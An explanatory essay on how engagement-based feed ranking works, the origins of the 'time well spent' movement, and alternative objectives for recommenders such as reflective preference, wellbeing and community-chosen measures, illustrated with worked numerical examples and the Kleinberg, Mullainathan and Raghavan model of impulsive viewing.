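# Optimising recommenders for "time well spent" instead of engagement

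## How engagement ranking works and where "time well spent" came from

Recommender systems are software that chooses and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Social networks, video sites, news aggregators and music services use them. Most large feeds sort items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a particular user will click, like, comment on, share or keep watching an item. "Time well spent" began as the slogan of a campaign against technology that captures attention for its own sake. It is now a loose name for proposals to sort feeds instead by what people endorse when they stop to consider it, or by what is good for them.

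Recommenders first used engagement as a substitute for ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a write-up of a 2020 workshop with platform staff and researchers, traces the history back to GroupLens in the mid-1990s. GroupLens asked readers of Usenet discussion groups to rate posts with a single keystroke, then predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix's early recommender used star ratings in the same way. But most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to behaviour they could record without asking, first clicks and purchases, then comments and watch time.

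Clicks were an imperfect measure of value to users from the beginning. A headline can attract a click and then disappoint the reader, and clickbait, as Partnership on AI put it, "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". Designers responded by recording how long a reader stayed on a page before coming back. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) warn that this kind of fix can replace one problem with another that is harder to measure. For example, moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

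### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

How engagement ranking works is easiest to see at X, formerly Twitter, because the company released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the notes to its May 2026 release, X describes two sources of candidate posts: the accounts a user follows, and a worldwide collection that the system searches for posts from other accounts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then estimates how likely the user is to take each of 19 actions on each remaining post.

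The next step turns those probabilities into one number per post. The formula that does this is the value function, and in its basic form it is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u, i)$$

Here *u* is the user, *i* the item, *a* an action such as a click, *P* the predicted probability of that action, and *w* the weight the company gives it. Pages about X's code on Mintlify, a software documentation host, give the same formula, with positive weights for sharing a post or following its author and negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. A post predicted to provoke those negative actions therefore ranks lower.

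Final rules then adjust the order. X, for example, lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. A rule like this is necessary because the formula scores each item separately. Without one, a news feed could fill its top ten places with stories about the same politician.

Published code has limits as evidence. Leibniz-HBI, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, doubted that a partial release would bring much clarity, partly because the role of Grok, X's own AI model, in setting priorities remained unclear. The weights matter most, and an earlier release included some. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, took them from a file that Twitter published in March 2023: a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the original author for 75. Those numbers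 are now out of date. Platforms change their weights often, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted, and Twitter had already updated that file once by the time the institute wrote.

### A worked example

Suppose a feed could put either a clip of somebody behaving outrageously or news from a friend at the top. For each item, the model predicts whether the user will click on it, whether they will comment on it, and whether they would call it worth their time if asked.

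| Item | Click | Comment | "Worth my time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage clip | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Friend's news | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

If we weight clicks at 1 and comments at 5 and ignore the last column, the clip scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.80. The friend's news scores 0.15 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.35, so the clip ranks higher.

Adding the last column with a weight *w* changes the clip's score to 0.80 + 0.20*w* and the score of the friend's news to 0.35 + 0.60*w*. The friend's news ranks higher when 0.40*w* > 0.45, or *w* > 1.125. Only the ratios between weights matter (multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the order), so a predicted "yes, worth my time" must count for slightly more than a predicted click for the friend's news to rank first.

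Penalising reports could produce the same reversal without a survey. If the clip also had a 2% chance of being reported, and reports had a weight of −25, its score would drop by 0.50 to 0.30, below the friend's 0.35. But this only works on items that annoy people enough to report them, and people regret watching plenty of things they never report.

The numbers in the example are invented, but giving comments more weight follows real practice. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day of discussion among 18 people, including staff of seven large platforms. The participants generally found that actions requiring more effort were better predictors of whether a user would keep coming back. A long comment was a better predictor than a short one, and a bookmark or a follow was better than a glance. Much of this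 rests on company data that outsiders cannot check, and the paper lists the public evidence separately.

Nobody has a settled method for choosing the weights. To find the weights that best retain users over the long run, a company can test different sets on different users, but these tests must be large and long, so it can try only a few combinations. It can instead look for patterns in past behaviour, which gives more precise estimates, but differences between users bias them. Real ranking formulas also often add hundreds of terms and adjustments to the simple sum.

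Companies put up with this because engagement ranking brings people back. Several platforms told the workshop that they keep a group of users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods, and that those users spend less time on the platform and return less often. In Twitter's version, which began in 2016, the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the normal feed in these comparisons contains much besides engagement predictions, that the "chronological" feed usually has quality filters too, and that the experiments measure only effects on viewers, not on the people who make the posts. So the comparison supports ranking over no ranking, but it doesn't show that a value function made up purely of engagement would beat one with other terms.

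### The kinds of signal

Those other terms come from several sources, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish engagement from quality signals. Engagement is any action a user takes on an item, including downvoting it or spending time watching it. A quality signal is a score that is the same for every viewer, on a scale where one end is clearly better, such as toxicity, spam or informativeness. Some of these scores come from paid raters, some from classifiers trained on raters' labels, and some from simple rules.

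In an item-level survey, the platform asks a sample of users about one item, for example "Was this worth your time?" The last column of the example is a predicted answer, since the platform asks few people and trains a model to predict how everyone else would respond. On many platforms, a small minority of users produces most of the likes and comments, so a formula that relies on engagement mostly reflects their behaviour. Random sampling also reaches users who rarely like or comment.

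User-level surveys ask about a person's overall experience or about the person, covering topics such as satisfaction with the app, bullying in the past week, and mood. The answers aren't about any particular item, so a company cannot simply add them to the sum used to rank items. They are more useful for comparing groups of users who had different feeds.

User controls are the settings and buttons people use to tell the feed what to show, such as "see less like this", "mute" or "follow". A like is not a control by this definition, because other users can see it and it affects later ranking only indirectly. The distinction is not strict in practice, since X's formula includes the predicted probability that a user will press "not interested", so X forecasts the use of a control as it does other behaviour.

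### What it means to say that a platform maximises something

Critics often say that platforms maximise engagement or time spent, and companies often deny it. Both can be right, because a company can hold an objective at four levels. The table adapts Cunningham and colleagues' scheme, and its last column states the accusation at each level.

| Level | What the company does with the measure | Typical measures | What "maximises time spent" would mean |
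|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Judges a team or the whole firm by the total | Daily users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts | Executives want total hours to rise |
| Holdout goal | Compares users who received 6 to 12 months of changes with a random group who did not | Change in daily users, views, quality | The changes taken together must add hours |
| Launch test | Decides after a week or two whether one change goes out to everyone | Change in clicks, views, quality | A change that cuts hours does not go out |
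| Value function | Scores each item for each user | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Predicted watch time has a large weight |

A firm could set retention as its company goal, track views in its launch tests, and rank by predicted comments. Saying that it "maximises comments" would then describe its ranking formula but not its company goal. A company can also announce a new goal without changing the formula, and users would see no difference until someone changed a weight or rejected a launch.

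The same measure can even move in opposite directions at different levels. Facebook once kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer quality terms, without penalties on clickbait, for example. After a month these users were more active on most counts, with views up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A team trying to maximise activity would therefore have removed the penalties based on a short launch test, but kept them based on the long holdout.

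Stray and colleagues list three common places where a value other than engagement can enter a feed. In training, it can be one of the things the model learns to predict. At launch, it can be a measure used to decide which changes go ahead. At serving, the system can move or remove individual items based on it.

### Where the phrase came from

The campaign started with email rather than ranking. Tristan Harris was a designer working on email at Google. In a talk that STVP published as *Questioning What You Do* (2024), he recalled meetings about whether something should bounce when the user scrolled. He felt that nobody was asking when email made "a real net-positive difference in your life". After a year he was burnt out and had more or less decided to leave.

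In 2013 Harris made a slide presentation for his colleagues, "A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention", which the psychologist Paul Marsden reproduces in *Google’s Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*. Harris argued that a handful of designers at Google, Apple and Facebook steered the attention of millions, and that "users make their own choices" was a poor defence when products exploited known weaknesses. He said that people are bad at predicting how long something will take, so they accept an invitation to see one tagged photo and spend twenty minutes on Facebook. Unpredictable rewards keep them checking, as slot machines do. They also fear missing something important and act before thinking when nothing slows them down, and stress makes all of these weaknesses worse. Harris argued that successful products win by using these weaknesses, so no company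 can stop alone without losing ground, and the change would have to come from an institution large enough to set standards.

His remedies were about interruption: fewer notifications, messages delivered in batches, and a little friction before a tempting action. The transcript contains neither a proposal for ranking a feed nor the words "time well spent". He comes closest when discussing related videos, where he describes a viewer who stays up until two or three in the morning and regrets it the next day. Later proposals try to close this gap between what people click on and what they endorse.

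Joe Edelman, a collaborator of Harris, wrote in a January 2018 open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, *Dear Zuck (and Facebook Product Teams)*, that he had coined "time well spent" five years earlier in a conversation with Harris, who then turned it into a movement. He added that News Feed was already their best example of what had to change. According to his Alignment Forum profile, *Joe Edelman*, he also devised a family of survey-based metrics under the same name, and these led directly to changes in the ranking of Facebook's News Feed and Apple's App Store. The claim about ranking changes deserves some caution because its only source is this biographical note.

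Harris took the idea to a wider public in a 2014 talk, *How better tech could protect us from distraction*, which he opens by asking what it means to spend our time well. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Vita Tristan Harris*, he left Google in 2016 and began to campaign that year through Time Well Spent, a non-profit initiative that later became the Center for Humane Technology.

Facebook took up the phrase on 4 January 2018, when Zuckerberg said one of his aims for the year was "making sure that time spent on Facebook is time well spent" (DW, *Zuckerberg makes 'fixing' Facebook a personal goal*, 2018). He repeated it a week later while announcing a change to News Feed. NBC News' *Facebook says big changes are coming to your news feed* reports that product teams were told to switch from helping users find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. Ingram's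 *Zuckerberg changes Facebook's focus to be more 'meaningful'* reports that Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site in the short term but thought the change would eventually be good for the business.

Axios' *Media Trends* reported that Facebook would stop measuring success by time spent and look to "engagement" such as comments, which is a change of company goal. The formula would change too. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote that Facebook already used reactions, comments and shares to place posts, and would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends. That is still a prediction of engagement, although of a more sociable kind. In the worked example, raising the weight on comments from 5 to 15 would put the outrage clip further ahead, 1.80 to 0.75, and the weight on "worth my time" would then have to exceed 2.625 to reverse the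 order. Facebook's emphasis on friends could have had the opposite effect, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone what the change did.

Zuckerberg and Harris meant different things by "time well spent". Digital Leadership Associates' *Is Facebook as addictive as tabacco?* reports that Zuckerberg meant research showing that people value their time on Facebook and feel better about themselves afterwards. Harris meant judging a company by what it contributes to people's lives instead of by comments and shares. Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* complained that a social movement had become a marketing strategy, and reported Harris's view that a company funded by advertising will always have a reason to maximise time. He is right about that incentive, but advertising can't be the whole explanation. Partnership on AI found that engagement was dominant in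 practical recommenders even at the BBC, since any service that nobody uses has failed, however it is funded.

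## What could replace engagement as the goal

Suppose Ruth opens a short-video app at ten in the evening and enjoys watching until midnight. The next morning she is tired and wishes she had gone to bed, but at ten that night she opens the app again. The first evening scores well on any engagement measure because she watched for two hours and came back. Choosing a different goal requires deciding whether to trust Ruth's opinion at midnight, her opinion at breakfast, or somebody else's.

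### Why behaviour is not enough

Most recommender designers rely on what economists call revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, call this habit behaviourism. Designers prefer clicks to ratings, judge changes by users' activity instead of asking them, and ignore what users say when it conflicts with what they do. Ekstrand and Willemsen would keep behavioural data because it is plentiful and very good at predicting what people will do next, but they argue that predicting what people will do is different from finding out what they need.

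People who say one thing and do another may have misunderstood their own desires, in which case a feed should follow their behaviour. But they may also be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, and a feed that follows it makes that harder. Ruth's viewing history would look the same in both cases. Ekstrand and Willemsen give a real example from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's key measure was people watching films, which did not distinguish subscribers who got value from the service from those who were addicted to it.

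The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that we cannot reliably infer people's preferences from their actions, and *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies his argument to feeds. If we see a smoker light a cigarette, for example, we can't tell whether she is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

More data would not solve this. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) discuss methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour. These methods commonly assume that people choose well apart from random slips, so a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit may appear to want to smoke. Lyngs and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who argued that such methods cannot work without assumptions about what people value or how they choose. Ruth's two hours could come from someone who wants videos and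 chooses well or someone who wants sleep and chooses badly late at night, and another month of viewing history would fit both explanations.

People sometimes engage with content they would not choose on reflection, and these lapses are probably not random. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioural data contain a disproportionate share of fast, emotional responses, so a model trained on them learns more about how people react than about what they would choose if they thought about it.

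None of this shows how often behaviour misleads. Ekstrand and Willemsen quote an industry researcher, Xavier Amatriain, who found that behavioural signals beat explicit ones "almost always", and they accept this for many film and shopping services. They focus on the exceptions, such as people who want to eat better or are tired of a feed full of posts they read only to get angry. We know Ruth may be one of these exceptions only because we asked her the next morning.

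### Six goals and one evening

| Goal | Who judges, and when | How to measure it | Was Ruth's evening a success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in the moment | Ruth, while watching | A question during the session | Yes |
| Endorsement afterwards | Ruth, the next day or month | A survey about past items or sessions | No |
| Ideal preference | Ruth, thinking about who she wants to be | Questions about her goals and ideal feed | Depends on her ideal |
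| Long-run retention | The company, from her visits over months | Days active per month | Yes |
| Measured wellbeing | Ruth, on a scale that researchers chose, over weeks to years | Surveys of mood and life satisfaction | One evening can't show it |
| Effects on society | The people affected, over months to years | Surveys and statistics about a community | One viewer can't show it |

Endorsement afterwards and ideal preference are both reflective preferences, meaning what people say they want, or are glad to have had, when they stop to think about it.

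Lyngs and colleagues compare several of these goals in a fictional dialogue at Gamaface, a technology company whose executives want to give users what they "really" want. Randy, a libertarian, would keep engagement as the goal but sometimes ask users to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to do given their options. He assumes that addicts would say they are not. But Ruth might well answer 9 at eleven o'clock because she is enjoying herself, and a lonely user with nothing else to do could give the same answer. Ruth would also give a low score while struggling through a demanding documentary that she is later glad to have seen.

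Asking Ruth afterwards would catch both her regret and her delayed approval of the documentary. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of what they were recommended and what they used over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matches their goals. They argue that informed judgements, perhaps made in retrospect, are better than immediate ones, and note that many people report watching more television than they later endorse.

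Regret also depends on what Ruth thinks she would have done instead. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines it as the loss a person feels when their choice turns out worse than an option they passed up. If Ruth sleeps badly anyway, her alternative may have been two hours of lying awake, in which case she would be blaming the app for tiredness it did not cause. Nichola, Gamaface's ethicist, points out that people can also feel no regret because they don't know what they missed.

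It also matters whether the survey is about single videos or the whole evening. At 30 seconds each, two hours of videos is 240 videos. Ruth could say that nearly every one was worth her time and still say that the evening was not. A feed ranked by answers to item-level surveys would do well on every video and still produce the evening she regrets, because she regrets how much she watched, and reordering the videos does little to change that.

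Ideal preference concerns what Ruth wishes she wanted, which philosophers call a second-order desire. She may wish she preferred reading before bed, in which case the evening was a failure, or she may wish she could enjoy videos without feeling guilty. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that recommenders learn such wishes, because feeds can change what people like and users sometimes consent to this. A rule against all influence on taste would not serve a listener who wants to learn to like jazz. Ideal preference is a poor goal when people describe an ideal they don't want to live up to every night. Ruth might ask for history lectures and find them a chore after a day's work.

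Retention can be measured without surveys, and its longer horizon catches some failures that clicks miss, such as clickbait. But it counts Ruth's return as a success whether she came back out of pleasure or habit. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, says that increased retention should reflect greater benefit to consumers, but it avoids precise claims about welfare because the mechanisms behind people's choices can have different welfare interpretations. Retention also counts it as a loss when someone finds a partner through a dating app and deletes the app.

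A company would probably struggle to detect addiction in its retention data. In *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, Docherty and Biega (2022) considered how each "yes" on an eight-question test for internet addiction, a diagnosis that researchers still dispute, would appear in engagement data. They expected only two to leave a visible pattern: needing more and more time online to feel satisfied, and repeatedly failing to cut back. A failed attempt to cut back might appear as a long absence followed by heavy use, but so might a trip without reliable internet. The platform generally can't observe the rest, which include lying to family about use and risking a job. It also can't tell whether a user stayed longer than they intended, because it doesn't know what they intended.

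Adding a healthy message to an engagement-ranked feed may not help either. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a large short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Both late-night and overall use rose instead, and the increase lasted. The authors attribute this to the recommender learning from users' new responses after the campaign changed what they saw. They measured only engagement, so the effect on users' welfare remains an open question.

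A company could measure wellbeing directly, but first it needs a definition. Docherty and Biega describe three accounts. On the hedonic account, wellbeing is feeling good and being free of pain, so Ruth's two pleasant hours count in favour of the videos and her tired morning counts against them. On the eudaimonic account, which goes back to Aristotle, wellbeing is living well and developing one's capacities. One review found 45 versions of this account and 63 measures. On the structural account, wellbeing depends on circumstances such as income, housing and discrimination.

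Surveys of subjective wellbeing usually cover good moods, bad moods and life satisfaction. In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) defends using even a single question, which asks people to rate their satisfaction with life as a whole from 0 to 10. The answers correlate with how people make major life decisions and are similarly reliable across cultures. However, it is hard to tell how much of a change in the answer came from the feed. A user's score may fall because a relationship ended, even if the feed hasn't changed. Mood is also a poor guide because a person who follows news of a war may feel worse for it and still want to know.

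The last goal concerns people other than the viewer. Ruth might enjoy a video full of false medical claims, endorse it the next day and pass it on to her neighbours. Stray argues that adding up each person's wellbeing cannot measure a community's, because people's choices affect others and their preferences conflict. A platform could use surveys to measure political hostility or tolerance, but he warns that a fall in measured polarisation might only mean that minority voices had gone quiet.

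### The charge of paternalism

People who override users' choices for the users' own good can be accused of imposing their own preferences. Lyngs and colleagues illustrate this with Warren Teitelman, who argued in the 1960s for computer systems that would correct users' mistakes by working out what they meant. Critics said that his systems did what Teitelman meant instead. Randy, a character in the paper, bluntly asks what gives a room of college-educated Silicon Valley staff the right to nudge other people towards poetry.

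One option is for the feed to take its goals from users themselves. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) uses a formal model of people with inconsistent preferences to propose a recommender that tries to identify the desires that temptation obscures, and that imposes no moral constraints beyond users' own desires. The paper adds that every system must choose between what users feel enriches them and what their behaviour suggests they want. A designer who ranks by clicks has therefore chosen the second for them.

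This is a good reply to the claim that designers would be forcing their own tastes on users, at least where the user is the judge. But it doesn't settle which of Ruth's judgements the feed should follow. Both are hers, and a feed that follows her judgement at breakfast will frustrate her at eleven at night.

The reply is weaker for goals that let other people make the judgement, as Nichola's proposals do. She would guide young users towards what similar people with more life experience engaged with and did not regret. Under another of her proposals, experts would identify conditions that make almost everyone miserable, such as loneliness, and users would choose a philosophy or religion to guide the rest. Letting users choose that guide answers part of Randy's complaint, but the experts would still decide which conditions count as miserable.

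Most people would also want the platform to be somewhat paternalistic in some cases. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) imagine that a system can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and that research shows dieting videos harm people with such disorders. They ask whether the platform may, or even must, refuse to show her the dieting videos she wants. Under a rule of always following the user's stated wishes, the platform would show her the videos, which is probably the wrong answer.

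Lyngs and colleagues would let users choose how the system infers their preferences, so that one person could have Randy's measure and another a measure based on regret. They cite research in which people's approval of a nudge depended mainly on whether they shared the idea of a good life behind it. The choice would help users who make it, but Stray expects most users to leave most settings alone, so the company would still decide for them by setting the default.

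### Wishes that sound respectable

The company could decide to trust Ruth at breakfast, but she might say she regrets the videos because adults are supposed to say that about their phones. Stray, Halevy and colleagues note that people tend to give survey answers that others would approve of, and that a question's wording and context can change the results considerably. Lyngs and colleagues add that the answer depends on when somebody asks. It is unclear whether Ruth's real preference is her latest answer or an average over the past week or year.

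These problems are likely to be worse for some questions than for others. People are more likely to give a flattering answer to "What would your ideal self watch?" than to "Are you glad you watched this?", because the second question is about a particular video. A company can also test a wish by granting it. It could give Ruth her history lectures for a month and then ask how she feels about her evenings. If she skipped the lectures and doesn't miss them, the wish was probably aspirational. If she watched less and is pleased about it, we have better reason to believe her. Researchers have begun to run experiments of this kind, which are more informative than general arguments about whether to trust what people say or what they do.

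Lyngs and colleagues concede that no alternative measure is obviously right. They write that every measure contains assumptions about human nature and the good life, and that there are few decisive arguments for preferring one. Their dialogue ends without a decision. But they don't consider all measures equally good, and they put clicks and time spent among the clearly worse ones. Ruth's case supports them. A company has to record her regret as well as her viewing time to learn that the two conflict, and it then still has to decide what to do about the conflict.

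### Ruth's life outside the app

Docherty and Biega would object that all of this focuses on Ruth and her phone. Perhaps she works two jobs and her free time starts at ten o'clock, or perhaps the videos distract her from money worries. They doubt that reducing use would help without dealing with the causes, and they compare nudging users towards healthier use to putting a plaster on a broken leg. They cite a study that found escapist motives behind heavy gaming among people with high stress and low self-esteem.

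Docherty and Biega also object to the phrase "time well spent" on political grounds. They argue that it makes wellbeing a matter of self-control, which suits companies because users take the blame while profitable use continues. A measure of individual use also leaves out racism, poverty and insecure work, which they say makes these problems seem unimportant. They would treat distress on a platform as a reason to investigate the conditions in which people live. They add that surveys of subjective wellbeing assume a largely Western idea of the individual, while other traditions give more weight to duty and social harmony.

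They are right that a measure of use cannot stand in for wellbeing, and no ranking formula will shorten Ruth's working day. But the choice of feed may still make a difference to her. A company can assign people at random to different feeds, so that hardship is about equally common in each group, and compare how well off the groups are. It can measure that difference without a full account of what makes a life go well. The objection matters more for how the company interprets the result, because a feed that helps the average user could still harm those with the hardest lives, and an average would hide this.

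More detailed measurement also has a drawback. Docherty and Biega argue that to model wellbeing accurately, a platform might have to collect intimate information about users' offline lives, which they don't recommend. They prefer to involve users in the design, since people are probably the best judges of what "well" means in their own circumstances. But they think this gives users work they did not ask for and may turn a social problem back into a technical one. They also want designers to consider not building some products.

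### Letting communities choose the measure

Stray takes participation further and proposes that the people a system affects should help choose what it optimises. The company first identifies the community and brings in its members. Together they choose a measure of wellbeing, which the company uses to judge its teams, to rank items, or both. Finally, it checks the results and adapts. Stray considers user controls essential but insufficient, partly because a manageable set of controls can't express everything people care about. Even if every user got exactly the feed they wanted, the combined result could still be bad for the community.

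One example is a service that matches donated food with volunteer drivers and local charities. Researchers worked with people from each group to model how they would weigh factors such as driving time, neighbourhood poverty and how long a charity had waited since its last donation. For each new donation, these models rank the possible matches, and a voting rule combines the rankings. According to Stray and colleagues, the researchers reported that the new system distributed food better and that participants thought it fairer.

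That service was a favourable case because it had a few groups with a shared purpose. It is much harder to say who Ruth's community is. It could be everyone who uses the app, the residents of her city, or people her age, and Stray points out that each answer is a decision about who counts. People who have never used an app can also have a stake in it, like the residents of a quiet street that a navigation system fills with cars. Any measure a company chooses will lose some of its meaning once creators learn to exploit it, so Stray recommends that companies keep monitoring and changing their measures. He also examined how Facebook and YouTube had introduced survey-based goals, and found no public record that either had consulted the users who were supposed to benefit.

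## Models of why people keep watching what they do not value

A viewing history can't show whether someone wanted to watch two hours of videos or failed to stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically. The platform in the model has no profit motive and aims only to make its users happy. It can still fail because it observes how long people stay, not what they get out of it.

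"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped that somebody would take the bowl away. An empty salad bowl is better evidence that the guest wants more, because people are less likely to eat salad on impulse.

### Two decision processes

The model splits a person into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the person really wants. Four numbers describe Ruth's situation:

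- *v̄* is the average value of an item to System 2 while she is still interested.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more. The paper calls this span.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks System 1, so that she goes straight on to the next one. The paper calls this moreishness.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes, such as sleeping.

After each item, if System 1 is hooked, Ruth watches the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, System 2 decides, and she stays only if she is still interested. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account how often System 1 will take over.

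### Session length and net value

A session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. Ruth loses interest with probability 1 − *q* after each item, so the wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, or five items if *q* is 0.8. Each of these items gives her *v̄* and takes away *W*, for a net gain of *v̄* − *W*.

Once her interest has gone, she can leave only when an item fails to hook her. The chance of at least one unwanted item is *p*, the chance of at least two is *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items on average. Each costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Expected session length *T* and expected net value *S* are therefore:

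$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression is negative, System 2 never opens the app and both quantities are zero.

Raising *p* lengthens the session and lowers its value. Raising *q* increases both, as long as items are worth more than *W*. Raising *v̄* increases only the value, since *v̄* doesn't appear in the formula for session length. Once Ruth is using the app, doubling the value of every video would not lengthen her session.

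### Clips against lessons

Suppose *W* is 1 and the app can fill Ruth's feed with either celebrity clips or cooking lessons. The clips are more compelling, but the lessons are worth slightly more to her.

| | Clips | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Moreishness, *p* | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Span, *q* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value per item, *v̄* | 1.8 | 2 |
| Wanted items | 5 | 5 |
| Unwanted items | 3 | 1 |
| Session length | 8 | 6 |
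| Net value | 5 × 0.8 − 3 = 1 | 5 × 1 − 1 = 4 |

A platform that maximises engagement shows Ruth the clips, because their engagement is 8 and that of the lessons is 6. She still opens the app, since a net value of 1 is better than nothing, but the lessons would have given her a net value of 4.

Suppose the platform makes the clips more compelling without changing anything else. At *p* = 0.8 her sessions reach 9 items and her net value falls to 0. If *p* rises any further, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only *p* changes, the longest sessions a platform can get are those that give the user no net value. The company would see engagement climb steadily and think it was succeeding until the user suddenly quit.

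### When watching and value rise together

Compelling content is often better too. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that *v̄* = 1.6 + 0.8*p*, while *q* stays at 0.8 and *W* at 1.

| *p* | Value per item | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2.2 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.87 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 0 |

Engagement and value rise together until *p* = 0.5, after which engagement keeps rising while value falls. As *p* increases, better items add value at a constant rate of 0.8/(1 − *q*), which is 4. Unwanted items reduce it at a rate of 1/(1 − *p*)², which starts at 1 and reaches 4 when *p* is 0.5. A platform that stopped there would serve Ruth best, but it could not identify that point from her session lengths.

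Engagement can also be misleading when *p* is zero and no impulse is involved. Suppose Ruth wants to fix a tap. One short video solves the problem, with *q* = 0.5 and *v̄* = 4, so she watches 2 items on average and gains 6. A drawn-out series has *q* = 0.8 and *v̄* = 2, so she watches 5 items on average and gains 5. A recommender that maximises engagement picks the series.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse than the most valuable content only if it has either a higher *p*, or both a higher *q* and a lower *v̄*. If the most engaging content does not have a higher *p*, its longer sessions must come from a higher *q*. If its items were then also worth at least as much, its net value would be at least as high, which contradicts the assumption that it is worse.

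In the model, engagement is therefore a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Under the paper's bound, maximising engagement reduces the user's net value by at most about 0.7, out of around 5, if *p* never exceeds 0.1, every item's value is within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed has sessions of 5 items. Whether engagement ranking works depends on the available content, and the platform can't observe *p*, *q* or *v̄* directly.

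### What a platform can infer from behaviour

Swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the formula for session length. Suppose each item is worth 4. With *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, Ruth watches 6 items on average and gains 14. With *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8, she also watches 6 on average but gains only 2. Recording more sessions doesn't help tell these cases apart, because the whole distribution of session lengths is the same in both.

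The company therefore needs some information besides behavioural data, and a small amount may be enough. One method is to test many changes to the feed and see whether those that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction in surveys. If they do, the company can keep using its plentiful behavioural data; otherwise it should rely on that data less.

Comparing long and short sessions within one feed is riskier. In the example, Ruth's average net value is 0.6 after a session of 5 clips and 2.7 after a session of 20, because her interest lasted in most sessions of that length. A company that surveyed her would find her most satisfied after her longest sessions and might conclude that the clips were good for her, even though the lessons would have given her 4 on average.

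The company could also ask people how long they meant to stay. Ruth meant to watch 5 clips and watched 8, and the company can infer *p* from the 3 extra clips. But minimising unwanted viewing would be a poor goal. Someone who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing, and in the second table the best feed has one unwanted item and is worth 4, while the feed with none is worth 3.

Counting visitors also helps, because people have different things to do with their time. Ruth would open the clips only if *W* were below 1.125, but she would open the lessons if it were below about 1.67. If *W* is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2 across the population, 42% of people use the clips and 78% use the lessons. Sessions are still longer with the clips, so a company that measures only the people who show up would miss that total viewing is higher with the lessons (4.7 items per person against 3.3).

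How people respond to some design features also provides clues. If many people leave straight after a suggested break, the content was probably what kept them watching. If autoplay lengthens gossip viewing much more than science viewing, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that these interpretations depend on the designer's assumptions about how the feature affects people, which the data alone can't confirm.

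### Why one correction does not fit every feed

Adding breaks to a feed can help users on one feed and harm them on another. In the model, mixing several kinds of item averages their *p*, *q* and *v̄*. A break is an item with little value and little pull that uses up little of the user's interest. Suppose one item in ten is a break with no value, no pull and no effect on interest. Ruth's net value from the clips rises from 1 to about 1.4, because the breaks give System 2 a chance to leave. Her net value from the lessons falls from 4 to about 3.6, because the breaks mostly interrupt things she wants to watch.

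On services where people pick the next video, the number of suggestions also matters. More suggestions give System 2 a better choice but System 1 more chances to act on impulse. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of triggering an impulse, five thumbnails have a 67% chance of triggering at least one. Maximising engagement tends to produce too many suggestions, though Kleinberg and colleagues also found a case where it produces too few, because people facing more temptation become choosier about staying on the service.

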